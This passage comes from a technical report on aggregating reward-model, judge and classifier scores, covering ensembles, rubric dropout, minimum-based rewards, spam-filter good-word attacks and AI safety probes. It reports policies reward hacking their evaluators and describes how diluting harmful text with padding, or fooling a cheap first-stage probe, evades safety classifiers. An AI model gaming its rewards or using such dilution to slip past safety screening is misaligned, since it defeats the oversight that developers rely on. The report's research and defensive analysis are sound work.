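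### Ensembles of reward models

For reward models, the early results were encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the last layer. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the training data and measured the quality of the final answers. They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

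- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement

Suppose the five models score one answer at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another at 1.8. The mean ranks the first answer higher, at 2.0 to 1.8, because one model greatly overrates it. The lowest score ranks the second higher, at 1.8 to 1. With λ at 0.5, the third rule also ranks the second higher, at 1.8 to 0.

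Coste and colleagues first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. All three rules led to better answers than single reward models did, by up to about 30%. The improvement reached about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, a rate meant to imitate disagreement among people. With those noisy labels, however, using the mean still led to worse answers once there were enough to choose from.

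They also trained a policy with each reward. The two cautious rules reduced reward hacking, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the answers were noticeably worse. Four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They built one kind of ensemble from five language models pretrained separately from scratch, and another from five copies of one pretrained model that differed only in the later training on preferences. When the largest of these reward models picked among a policy's summaries of Reddit posts, the picks beat the same policy's ordinary summaries this often, according to a larger reward model:

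| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five copies of one pretrained model, mean | 87.3% |
| Five separately pretrained models, mean | 90.0% |

Pretraining the ensemble members separately helped because it made their mistakes more varied. The rule for combining their scores mattered less. Taking the mean was usually the best option or close to it. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives, though it was slightly better on summaries with smaller reward models.

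But even the separately pretrained members shared some mistakes. In training for helpful dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members. In summarisation, the ensemble's outputs doubled in length and copied more of the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member gives a higher score for each of these changes, so using the mean or the lowest score doesn't remove the reward for them.

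Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy's answers far from the data the reward models learned from, where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong way. This could also explain why the ensembles in Coste and colleagues' study did better. Their labels were synthetic and came from a single model, and averaging removes the kind of error that random label noise causes.

Several later methods reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three last layers and found that it worked about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small trainable add-ons resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of last layers. In both methods, the ensemble members share one pretrained model, so they lack the variety that helped most in Eisenstein and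 colleagues' experiments.

### How many independent judges is an ensemble worth?

Recent work measures how much the members' errors overlap. If J judges make errors of similar size and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

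Adding judges can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is less than five when ρ is 0.21. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for the accuracy of an ensemble with correlated members. Using better judges may not solve this either, since Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate ones, including those from different companies.

The same problem affects rubric judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear gain from taking the median of several judges instead of using the best one. It also reports 83 cases where Jev, a cheaper judging model, was confidently wrong, and the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

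Comparing judges' scores doesn't reveal an error that all the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this by treating each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Raising the quality by some amount and lowering every error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Five scores of 8 could therefore mean that an answer is worth 8, or that it is worth 5 and every judge overrates it by 3. Neither penalising disagreement nor taking the lowest score helps in the second case.

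These shared errors matter more when a policy offers many answers to choose from. Suppose an ensemble picks the best of K answers, and its errors vary from answer to answer with variance v. Setting aside any constant bias, and assuming that very large errors are rare, Afrin and Shihab show that it overrates its pick on average by at most

√(2v × ln K)

If each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and there are 32 answers, this limit is about 2.6 points for one judge and 1.3 for four independent judges. In tests with real reward models, however, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which would put the limit at 2.1.

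They also had five judges pick among 32 answers by a small model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. Choosing by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and choosing by their lowest score did so for 10.8%, a difference too small to favour either rule. The test is weak evidence about which rule is better, since only about 3% of the small model's answers were correct.

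Training can push a policy further towards shared mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a model learned school mathematics from a reward based on how likely an evaluator was to say that the model's answer was correct. With long enough training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical one.

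Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators, the model itself and three others from different families. An average of logarithms falls sharply if even one evaluator gives a correct answer a very low probability, so it should be harder to exploit than a plain average of probabilities. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Giving a single evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

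### Rubric Dropout: leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, vary the rubric instead of the judge. At each training step, they leave out a random share of each prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. All the answers to a prompt at that step are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards are still comparable in GRPO. The judge grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

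They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the model's answers to prompts from separate benchmarks. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much, so it is too expensive to score every training answer. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

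The table shows the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600:

| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

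Dropout, which leaves out some of the rubric's criteria, mostly slows the decline in score. For the 8B medical model, the best score during training was about the same with and without it. In science, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. In a separate medical test, leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

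The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once, but they did two runs of the 4B medical model with half the rubric's criteria left out. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, which is no better than the full rubric's 23.2. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped at every model size, by up to 7 points.

They also tried leaving out similar criteria together, because a near-duplicate of an omitted criterion can still reward the same shortcut. This improved the reported scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over leaving out criteria independently. But the largest gain came from the same 4B medical setting, where leaving them out independently had scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

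Yang and colleagues call the method an implicit ensemble, because each random selection of criteria is a slightly different reward. A normal ensemble applies all its members to every answer, while dropout applies one at a time over the course of training. The spam experiments also used random subsets, but those filters learned new weights for their remaining signals, whereas dropout keeps the weights fixed. If every criterion has the same chance of being left out, the average reward over all selections is proportional to the original sum, so dropout doesn't make the weights more equal.

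Dropout adds noise, and the noise is greatest when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer is 1 point above its group's average because of one criterion, and another is 1 point above because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both answers lead by 0.5 on average. But the first answer's lead is either 1 or 0 at each step, while the second's usually stays between about 0.3 and 0.7. This may make it harder for the policy to settle on a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, although Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

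Dropout doesn't stop easy criteria from compensating for a critical failure. In the stroke rubric, it would sometimes remove the criterion that requires advice to get emergency care, and an answer without that advice could then earn full marks. Yang and colleagues mention exempting certain criteria from dropout but haven't tested it. Dropout also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. For the 8B medical model, the training judge gave credit that the stronger judge denied on 40.4% of all criteria when training used the full rubric, and on 37.2% when it left out half the criteria.

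## What changes when the sum is replaced by a minimum, a cap or another function?

Rubric Dropout changes which criteria go into a sum, but designers can also replace the sum itself. The table applies seven ways of combining scores to two example answers, using five criteria each scored from 0 to 1. The lopsided answer scores 0.1 on a critical criterion and 0.9 on the other four, while the even answer scores 0.6 on all five. The last column gives the highest result the lopsided answer could reach without improving on the critical criterion.

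| Rule | Formula | Lopsided answer | Even answer | Limit for lopsided answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (shown as an average) | (x₁ + … + x₅) / 5 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Capped sum | Average of min(xᵢ, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Concave transform | Average of √xᵢ | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × x₅)^(1/5) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Minimum | Lowest xᵢ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
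| Median | Middle xᵢ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | Average without the highest and lowest xᵢ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Only the minimum completely prevents a high score from offsetting a low one. With a geometric mean, doubling one score offsets halving another, although nothing offsets a zero. A concave transform gives less credit for each further point, but the square root doesn't reduce the credit enough here to stop the lopsided answer from scoring higher.

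The median and the trimmed mean make offsetting easier because they discard extreme scores, including the low score from a failed critical criterion. Both rules suit several judges scoring the same thing, where one odd score is probably a mistake and an adversary has to fool three of five judges to control the median. They don't suit a list of different requirements. The median would also be useless for SpamAssassin's tests, because most tests don't match any given message, so it would nearly always be zero.

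### A cap on favourable points

A spam filter can limit how much the favourable signals subtract in total:

score = suspicious points − min(c, favourable points)

With c at 1.5, the message from the earlier worked example stays flagged at 5.5. But c is hard to choose, because no cap can separate the padded watch advert from the collector's honest letter. Each has 6.352 suspicious points and 1.9 favourable ones, and a cap uses the same two totals as the sum. If c is 1.5, both score 4.852 and pass. If c is 1.0, both score 5.352 and the filter blocks them.

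A cap also has to be in the right place. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the standard rubric reward clips the normalised sum to between 0 and 1. The upper limit has no effect, because the normalised sum can't exceed 1. The lower limit is unhelpful, because once an answer's faults have brought its reward down to zero, further faults don't reduce it.

### Making extra points worth less

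A learned reward model has no natural cap, because its scores don't show where "good enough" begins. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, set that point by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. Reward models trained on human choices usually treat the difference between two scores as the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If an answer counts as good when people would prefer it to the reference, the probability that it is good is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The transformed reward is the logarithm of that probability:

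u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Each transformed reward is the logarithm of a probability, so adding the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. If the two judgements are independent for any given answer, that product is the probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless, which is why summing the transformed rewards approximates a logical AND.

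Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each property, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The raw rewards add up to about 4.39 for both answers, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The transformed rewards correspond to probabilities of 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the other.

The transform also reduces the incentive to improve an answer that is already good. In theory, with a KL penalty of strength 1, raising an answer's chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% makes the policy about 10 times as likely to give that answer under the raw reward, and 1.01 times as likely under the transformed reward. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so the tenfold increase would mostly reinforce noise.

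An answer that only matches the reference has a transformed reward of log 0.5, about −0.69, and no answer can score above 0, so going beyond the reference on one property can add at most 0.69. That gain can still offset a loss on another property. Raising one probability from 50% to nearly 100% makes up for a fall in the other from 50% to about 25%.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum produced more wins than the best of nine plain weighted sums, however far training had moved the policy. It also did better at picking the best of up to 191 answers from the starting model. Reward hacking has little chance to develop in that setting, so they attribute the gain to the AND effect. When they trained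 on each property separately, the transform reduced known shortcuts such as writing lists or telling users to see a professional.

The evidence is limited because the larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training, so a bias in that data could look like an improvement. The method also depends on a sensible reference for each prompt. When the reference was fixed at zero for every prompt, the policy did worse than with no transform.

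Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a curve from economics, where each further unit of a good brings less satisfaction. Their transform has a threshold τ, a penalty β for scores below it and a curvature γ for scores above it:

u = [(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) if r is above τ

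u = β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ

When γ is 1, the upper part becomes ln(r − τ + 1). They used τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, so raising a score from −3 to 0 adds 6 to the transformed score, while raising it from 0 to 3 adds only about 1.4. Unlike the log-sigmoid, this curve has no upper bound.

They applied the transform to harmlessness only and added the ordinary helpfulness reward. Extra helpfulness can therefore still offset harm, but below the threshold it takes twice as much. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and had a larger Gemma model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The win rates leave out ties:

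| Version of the transform | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| No extra penalty below the threshold | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| No flattening above the threshold | 65% | 52% | 60% |

The full transform made answers less harmful without making them less helpful. In one example, a user asked what makes up a culture besides food. The model trained on the plain sum praised the question and added a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, while the model trained with the transform talked about community.

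The second row is odd because flattening high harmlessness scores should leave the policy freer to pursue helpfulness, yet without the extra penalty it mostly avoided answering. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings. They compared it only with an equally weighted sum, so some of the improvement might have come from simply giving harmlessness more weight.

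### Credit by the worst step

Some reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, and training normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace that sum with a minimum. If an answer has n steps and step w has the lowest reward, the two rules (without discounting later steps) are

summed credit for step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n

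worst-step credit for step t = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps up to the worst one share the blame because they led to it, while later steps have no effect on the minimum. One of the paper's examples is a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. It begins with three steps of thinking about the problem and continues with six steps of solving it:

| Step | Reward | Summed credit | Worst-step credit |
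|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards makes the thinking steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, even though the answer is wrong. A model trained this way learned to write out its thinking and never solve the problem. Basing credit on the worst step also discourages the thinking steps when they lead to a wrong solution.

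In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softened minimum. They multiply each step's reward by a weight that is larger for lower rewards, then add up the results as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]

As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. They set T to 0.1 and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

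| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.5 |
| Step rewards, summed | About 30 |
| Step rewards, worst-step credit | 49.3 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 |
| Worst-step credit, plus correct answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 |

Training with summed credit collapsed at step 25, and adding rewards for correct answers didn't prevent the collapse. The score for summed credit is from step 80, while the scores for the other trained models are from each run's best checkpoint, but the choice of checkpoint can't explain a gap this large.

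The combined method's lead is less certain, because most of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0 for the combined method, 45.4 for worst-step credit and 45.3 for correct answers only. However, the combined method also had the highest average on both of the other trained models.

A minimum doesn't help if the reward model can wrongly give every step a high score. Around training step 270, the policy trained only on worst-step credit began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step from only the text up to that point, so it gives these openings a high score even though no solution follows. When an answer's only step scores well, no other step can lower the minimum. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems largely prevented this.

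### When one reward is easier to earn

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a general result about which functions let an easy reward displace a hard one. In their model, a policy chooses between aiming for a correct answer, aiming for a short one and doing neither. A function f combines two yes-or-no rewards, for correctness and brevity. It treats them alike and gives more for earning one than for earning none. Let η be the chance that an answer earns both rewards, and ρ the chance that an attempt at a correct answer otherwise succeeds. Aiming for brevity then earns more on average than aiming for correctness, by

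(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. Even if attempts at correctness succeed 90% of the time, the policy eventually aims only for brevity from any starting point. The proof covers averaged GRPO updates in a model with three actions, so real training runs may not all follow this tendency.

Li and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to a minimum or a product, because both are zero when the policy earns only one reward. But neither function favours correctness over brevity, because both strategies earn the full reward with the same probability, η. If no answer can be both short and correct, the reward is always zero.

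Li and colleagues propose a reward function that gives credit for a correct answer and adds a bonus for brevity only if the answer is correct. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with this conditional bonus and, separately, with the sum, and gave it four attempts at each problem. It solved 58.1% of the problems with the conditional bonus and 22.0% with the sum. With the conditional bonus, its answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. In one example, a smaller model was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on the sum, it answered "1" with no working. After training with the conditional bonus, it worked through a short calculation and got the right answer, 4.

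Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* keeps the sum but adjusts its weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. In a run with fixed weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five steps while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive weights.

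However, compliance with the required format was weaker, at 70.2% instead of 94.4%. Adaptive weights also don't remove compensation, because all answers at a given step get the same weights. A wrong answer can still earn points for being short and well formatted.

### Scoring a message in parts

A spam filter can apply the worst-case idea to parts of a message. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, split each message and treat it as spam if any part looks like spam. If the filter gives part j a spam probability of pⱼ, the probability for the message is

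P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

Adding a harmless part can't lower this number if the other parts stay the same, which depends on how the filter splits the message. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four splitting methods. One cuts the message in half. Another sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups, so adding good words doesn't change the spam-like group. The other two compare the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one.

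They tested the filters on 36,674 emails in date order, always training on older mail than they tested on. They then added 500 good words to half of the spam. Each filter's threshold was set so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam:

| Filter | Spam caught, no added words | Spam caught, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Naive Bayes on the whole message | 98.4% | 50.0% |
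| Split in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Only half of the spam had added words, so a result near 50% means that nearly all the padded messages got through. Splitting by type of word blocked most of them, without any training on padded spam.

Splitting messages lowered accuracy on ordinary mail. Jorgensen and colleagues don't give a separate false positive rate, but they report how often each filter rates a random spam message above a random legitimate one. Without added words, logistic regression did so 98.1% of the time and the filter that splits messages by type of word did so 94.6% of the time, so splitting nearly tripled the share of wrongly ordered pairs. Flagging a message for its worst part also adds false positives in the same way as going by the most severe ensemble member, and the effect is largest for messages split into many parts.

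Senders can easily defeat a filter that cuts messages in half. If a sender adds 500 words after a 100-word advert, the half that contains the advert also contains 200 of the added words. Inserting three good words before and after every six words of the advert reduced the share of spam caught from 67.3% to 50.6%.

Splitting by type of word also has limits. In the main test, only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 that the filters used. When Jorgensen and colleagues added every favourable word the filter used to every spam message, the split filter caught 74.3% of the spam and logistic regression caught 5.7%. Only 77.2% of the messages the split filter flagged were spam. The researchers considered all the filters defeated by this attack, but a spammer is unlikely to know all those words.

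### What a minimum costs

The main objection to a minimum is noise. Suppose an answer deserves 0.8 on each of 20 criteria and the judge's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average will be close to 0.8, but the minimum will be about 0.61. The minimum will vary more than twice as much as the average between gradings. If the judge is much less consistent on one criterion than on the others, that criterion will often determine the reward.

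Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, found signs of this when choosing among up to 128 solutions to each mathematics problem. Ranking solutions by their average step score worked slightly better than using their lowest score, and using their highest worked badly. They still chose the minimum because one wrong step invalidates a proof. That reasoning is sound if the scores are accurate, but an average smooths out scoring errors. The comparison also favours the average more than training would, because the models that wrote these solutions had not been trained to exploit the scores.

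Like a veto, a minimum can leave a policy with little to learn from. If the policy has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of 20 yes-or-no criteria, all eight answers in a group will score zero about 91% of the time. Graded scores help, but improving on any criterion except the worst still doesn't raise the reward.

Grouped criteria, GEAR's partial discounts and Cheng and colleagues' softened minimum are all compromises between a sum and a strict rule. The softened minimum gives the lopsided answer in the opening table 0.10 when T is 0.1 and 0.61 when T is 1. The even answer gets 0.60 in both cases, so the lopsided answer is ahead again when T is 1.

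## Do these defences work for AI safety classifiers?

A safety classifier screens what users send to an AI system, what the system replies, or the system's internal states, and usually blocks the exchange if its score passes a threshold. Most current safety classifiers are neural networks, so they don't simply add up a score for each word as a spam filter does. But some parts of them still compute sums or averages, and those parts can have the same weaknesses.

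### Where the sums are

A neural classifier processes each word together with the text around it, so a word has no fixed weight. "Attack" may raise the score in a question about computer networks and have no effect in one about chess. An adversary therefore can't rely on a list of favourable words with known values.

Classifiers and learned reward models both compute a sum in their last layer. Classifiers also add scores when they average them over a text, and operators add scores when they combine several detectors.

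The clearest case is a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of the model it protects. Activations are the numbers that a language model calculates for each token as it processes a text. A linear probe scores a token as

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b

The h's are the activations, the w's are learned weights and b is a constant. This is the additive score from the start of this report, but each h depends on all the text up to its token. The offset condition holds for the activations, but the adversary can change them only by changing the text.

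Developers like probes because they reuse activations that the main model has already calculated. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

### How harmless text dilutes a harmful passage

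A probe scores every token, so it needs a rule for combining those scores into one score for the whole text. The simplest rule is to take the mean. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 4 each, harmless tokens score 0, and the threshold is 1. Adding 300 harmless tokens brings the mean down to the threshold. If harmless tokens score −1 instead, 150 are enough.

Dilution works without favourable signals, although they speed it up. A spam filter that divides its total score by message length is also vulnerable to dilution.

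In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured the effect with probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed in very long prompts full of ordinary code. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.1% of these requests, compared with 13.7% of harmful requests in short prompts.

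Classifiers that are separate language models also have this problem. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers on harmful samples placed in neutral Wikipedia text. On average, the classifiers caught 76.0% of the harmful samples in texts of about 250 words, but 25.1% in texts of about 32,000 words. Their accuracy on harmless samples hardly changed.

Length alone could have caused some of this, so Chen and colleagues also filled the long texts with copies of the harmful sample. Detection then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. In another test, on six of the classifiers, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when the classifiers received only the harmful sample, but fell to 24.0% when they received an equally short piece of the surrounding text. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part stays in.

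The likely mechanism is attention, which also takes an average: a language model combines information from different positions in a text using weights that add up to 1. At the position where the classifier outputs its verdict, the share of attention on the harmful sample was between 3.0 and 5.1 times smaller in the longest texts than in the shortest. The gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a similar effect in general language models, which became worse at picking out a fixed number of harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew.

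### Using the highest-scoring passage

The obvious remedy is to replace the mean with a maximum, as Jorgensen and colleagues did when they scored emails in parts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a version for probes that averages the scores in a short moving window and takes the highest average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, describe another that Anthropic tried, an exponential moving average:

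running score at token t = 0.5 × score of token t + 0.5 × running score at token t − 1

The final score is the highest running score. If harmless tokens score 0 and harmful ones score 1, one harmless token misjudged as harmful raises the running score only to 0.5, while four harmful tokens in a row raise it to about 0.94. In tests, this probe's performance fell between that of classifiers using about 2% and 9% as much compute as the protected model. The probe that used the mean did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which used 0.6% as much.

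Kramár and colleagues compared several rules on long prompts:

| Detector | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest token scores from 20 learned scoring rules | 0.0% | 82.1% |
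| Average weighted by attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Taking the maximum solves the dilution problem but can produce many false positives on long texts, because the classifier has more chances to make a mistake. If each passage has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the classifier flags about 0.1% of harmless texts with 10 passages and 9.5% of those with 1,000. Kramár and colleagues also set their thresholds on short prompts, where the maximum is taken over fewer tokens. Among the probes in the table trained only on short prompts, the short window did best because isolated errors don't trigger it and it doesn't average over the whole text.

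Training on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times the computing resources. For existing classifiers, Chen and colleagues suggest splitting the input into chunks and checking each one. With chunk settings that depended on input length, this improved the average result of six classifiers across five benchmarks by 22%.

Anthropic's newer probes also smooth their scores over neighbouring tokens. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the scores over a 16-token window and give most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. The training labels describe whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin innocently, so without the weighting, training would penalise the probe for correctly rating the beginning as harmless. On stored attacks, smoothing and weighting together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and a window much longer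 than 16 tokens made the probe worse.

The advantage of a maximum over a mean is therefore well tested on safety classifiers, at least with stored attacks and long prompts. However, a maximum can miss harm that is apparent only from several passages together, because no single passage scores high.

### Screening in stages

Checking everything with a large classifier is expensive, so developers use a cheap detector to select what the large one checks. Anthropic's system has gone through several versions. The announcement of the original method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. The developers then adjusted its thresholds and training data. The paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the updated version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage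 points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

That version judged prompts and replies separately, and attackers exploited the missing context. Its successor uses an exchange classifier, which judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then made the system cheaper by adding a first stage. They compared four designs that protect against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

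| Design | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

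A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Anthropic says the final design adds about 1% more computation. The design's refusal rate comes from a month of testing the classifiers on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper compares this 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system, which makes the improvement look larger than it probably is. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The final design's main advantage is that it takes little compute.

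In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then adds the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A low score from one detector can therefore offset a high score from the other. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that the probe sends exchanges scoring above −2 to the classifier, and the system blocks those with a final score above 0. If the probe gives −1.5 and the classifier gives 1.5, the final score is −0.15 and the system allows the exchange, even though the classifier alone rated it as harmful.

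This effect is limited because an exchange must score above a threshold on the probe to reach the classifier. In the example, the threshold is −2, so the probe can subtract at most 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 points from the combined score of an exchange that reaches the classifier, and any classifier score above about 2.44 leads to a block. The cap on favourable points in a spam filter works in a similar way. The limitation is that exchanges the probe scores below −2 never reach the classifier.

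Stages run in sequence form a conjunctive rule that favours letting exchanges through, because the system blocks only those that look suspicious at both stages. If the probe sends 95% of attacks to the second stage and the combined score catches 95% of those, the whole system catches about 90%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may find the first stage, which uses little compute, easier to fool.

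In Google's design, the cheap detector is a probe that can also block a prompt by itself. It accepts prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The uncertainty in these results is large enough that many of the differences between settings could be due to chance. Google has since used what it learned to deploy probes in Gemini.

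### Vetoes for grave categories

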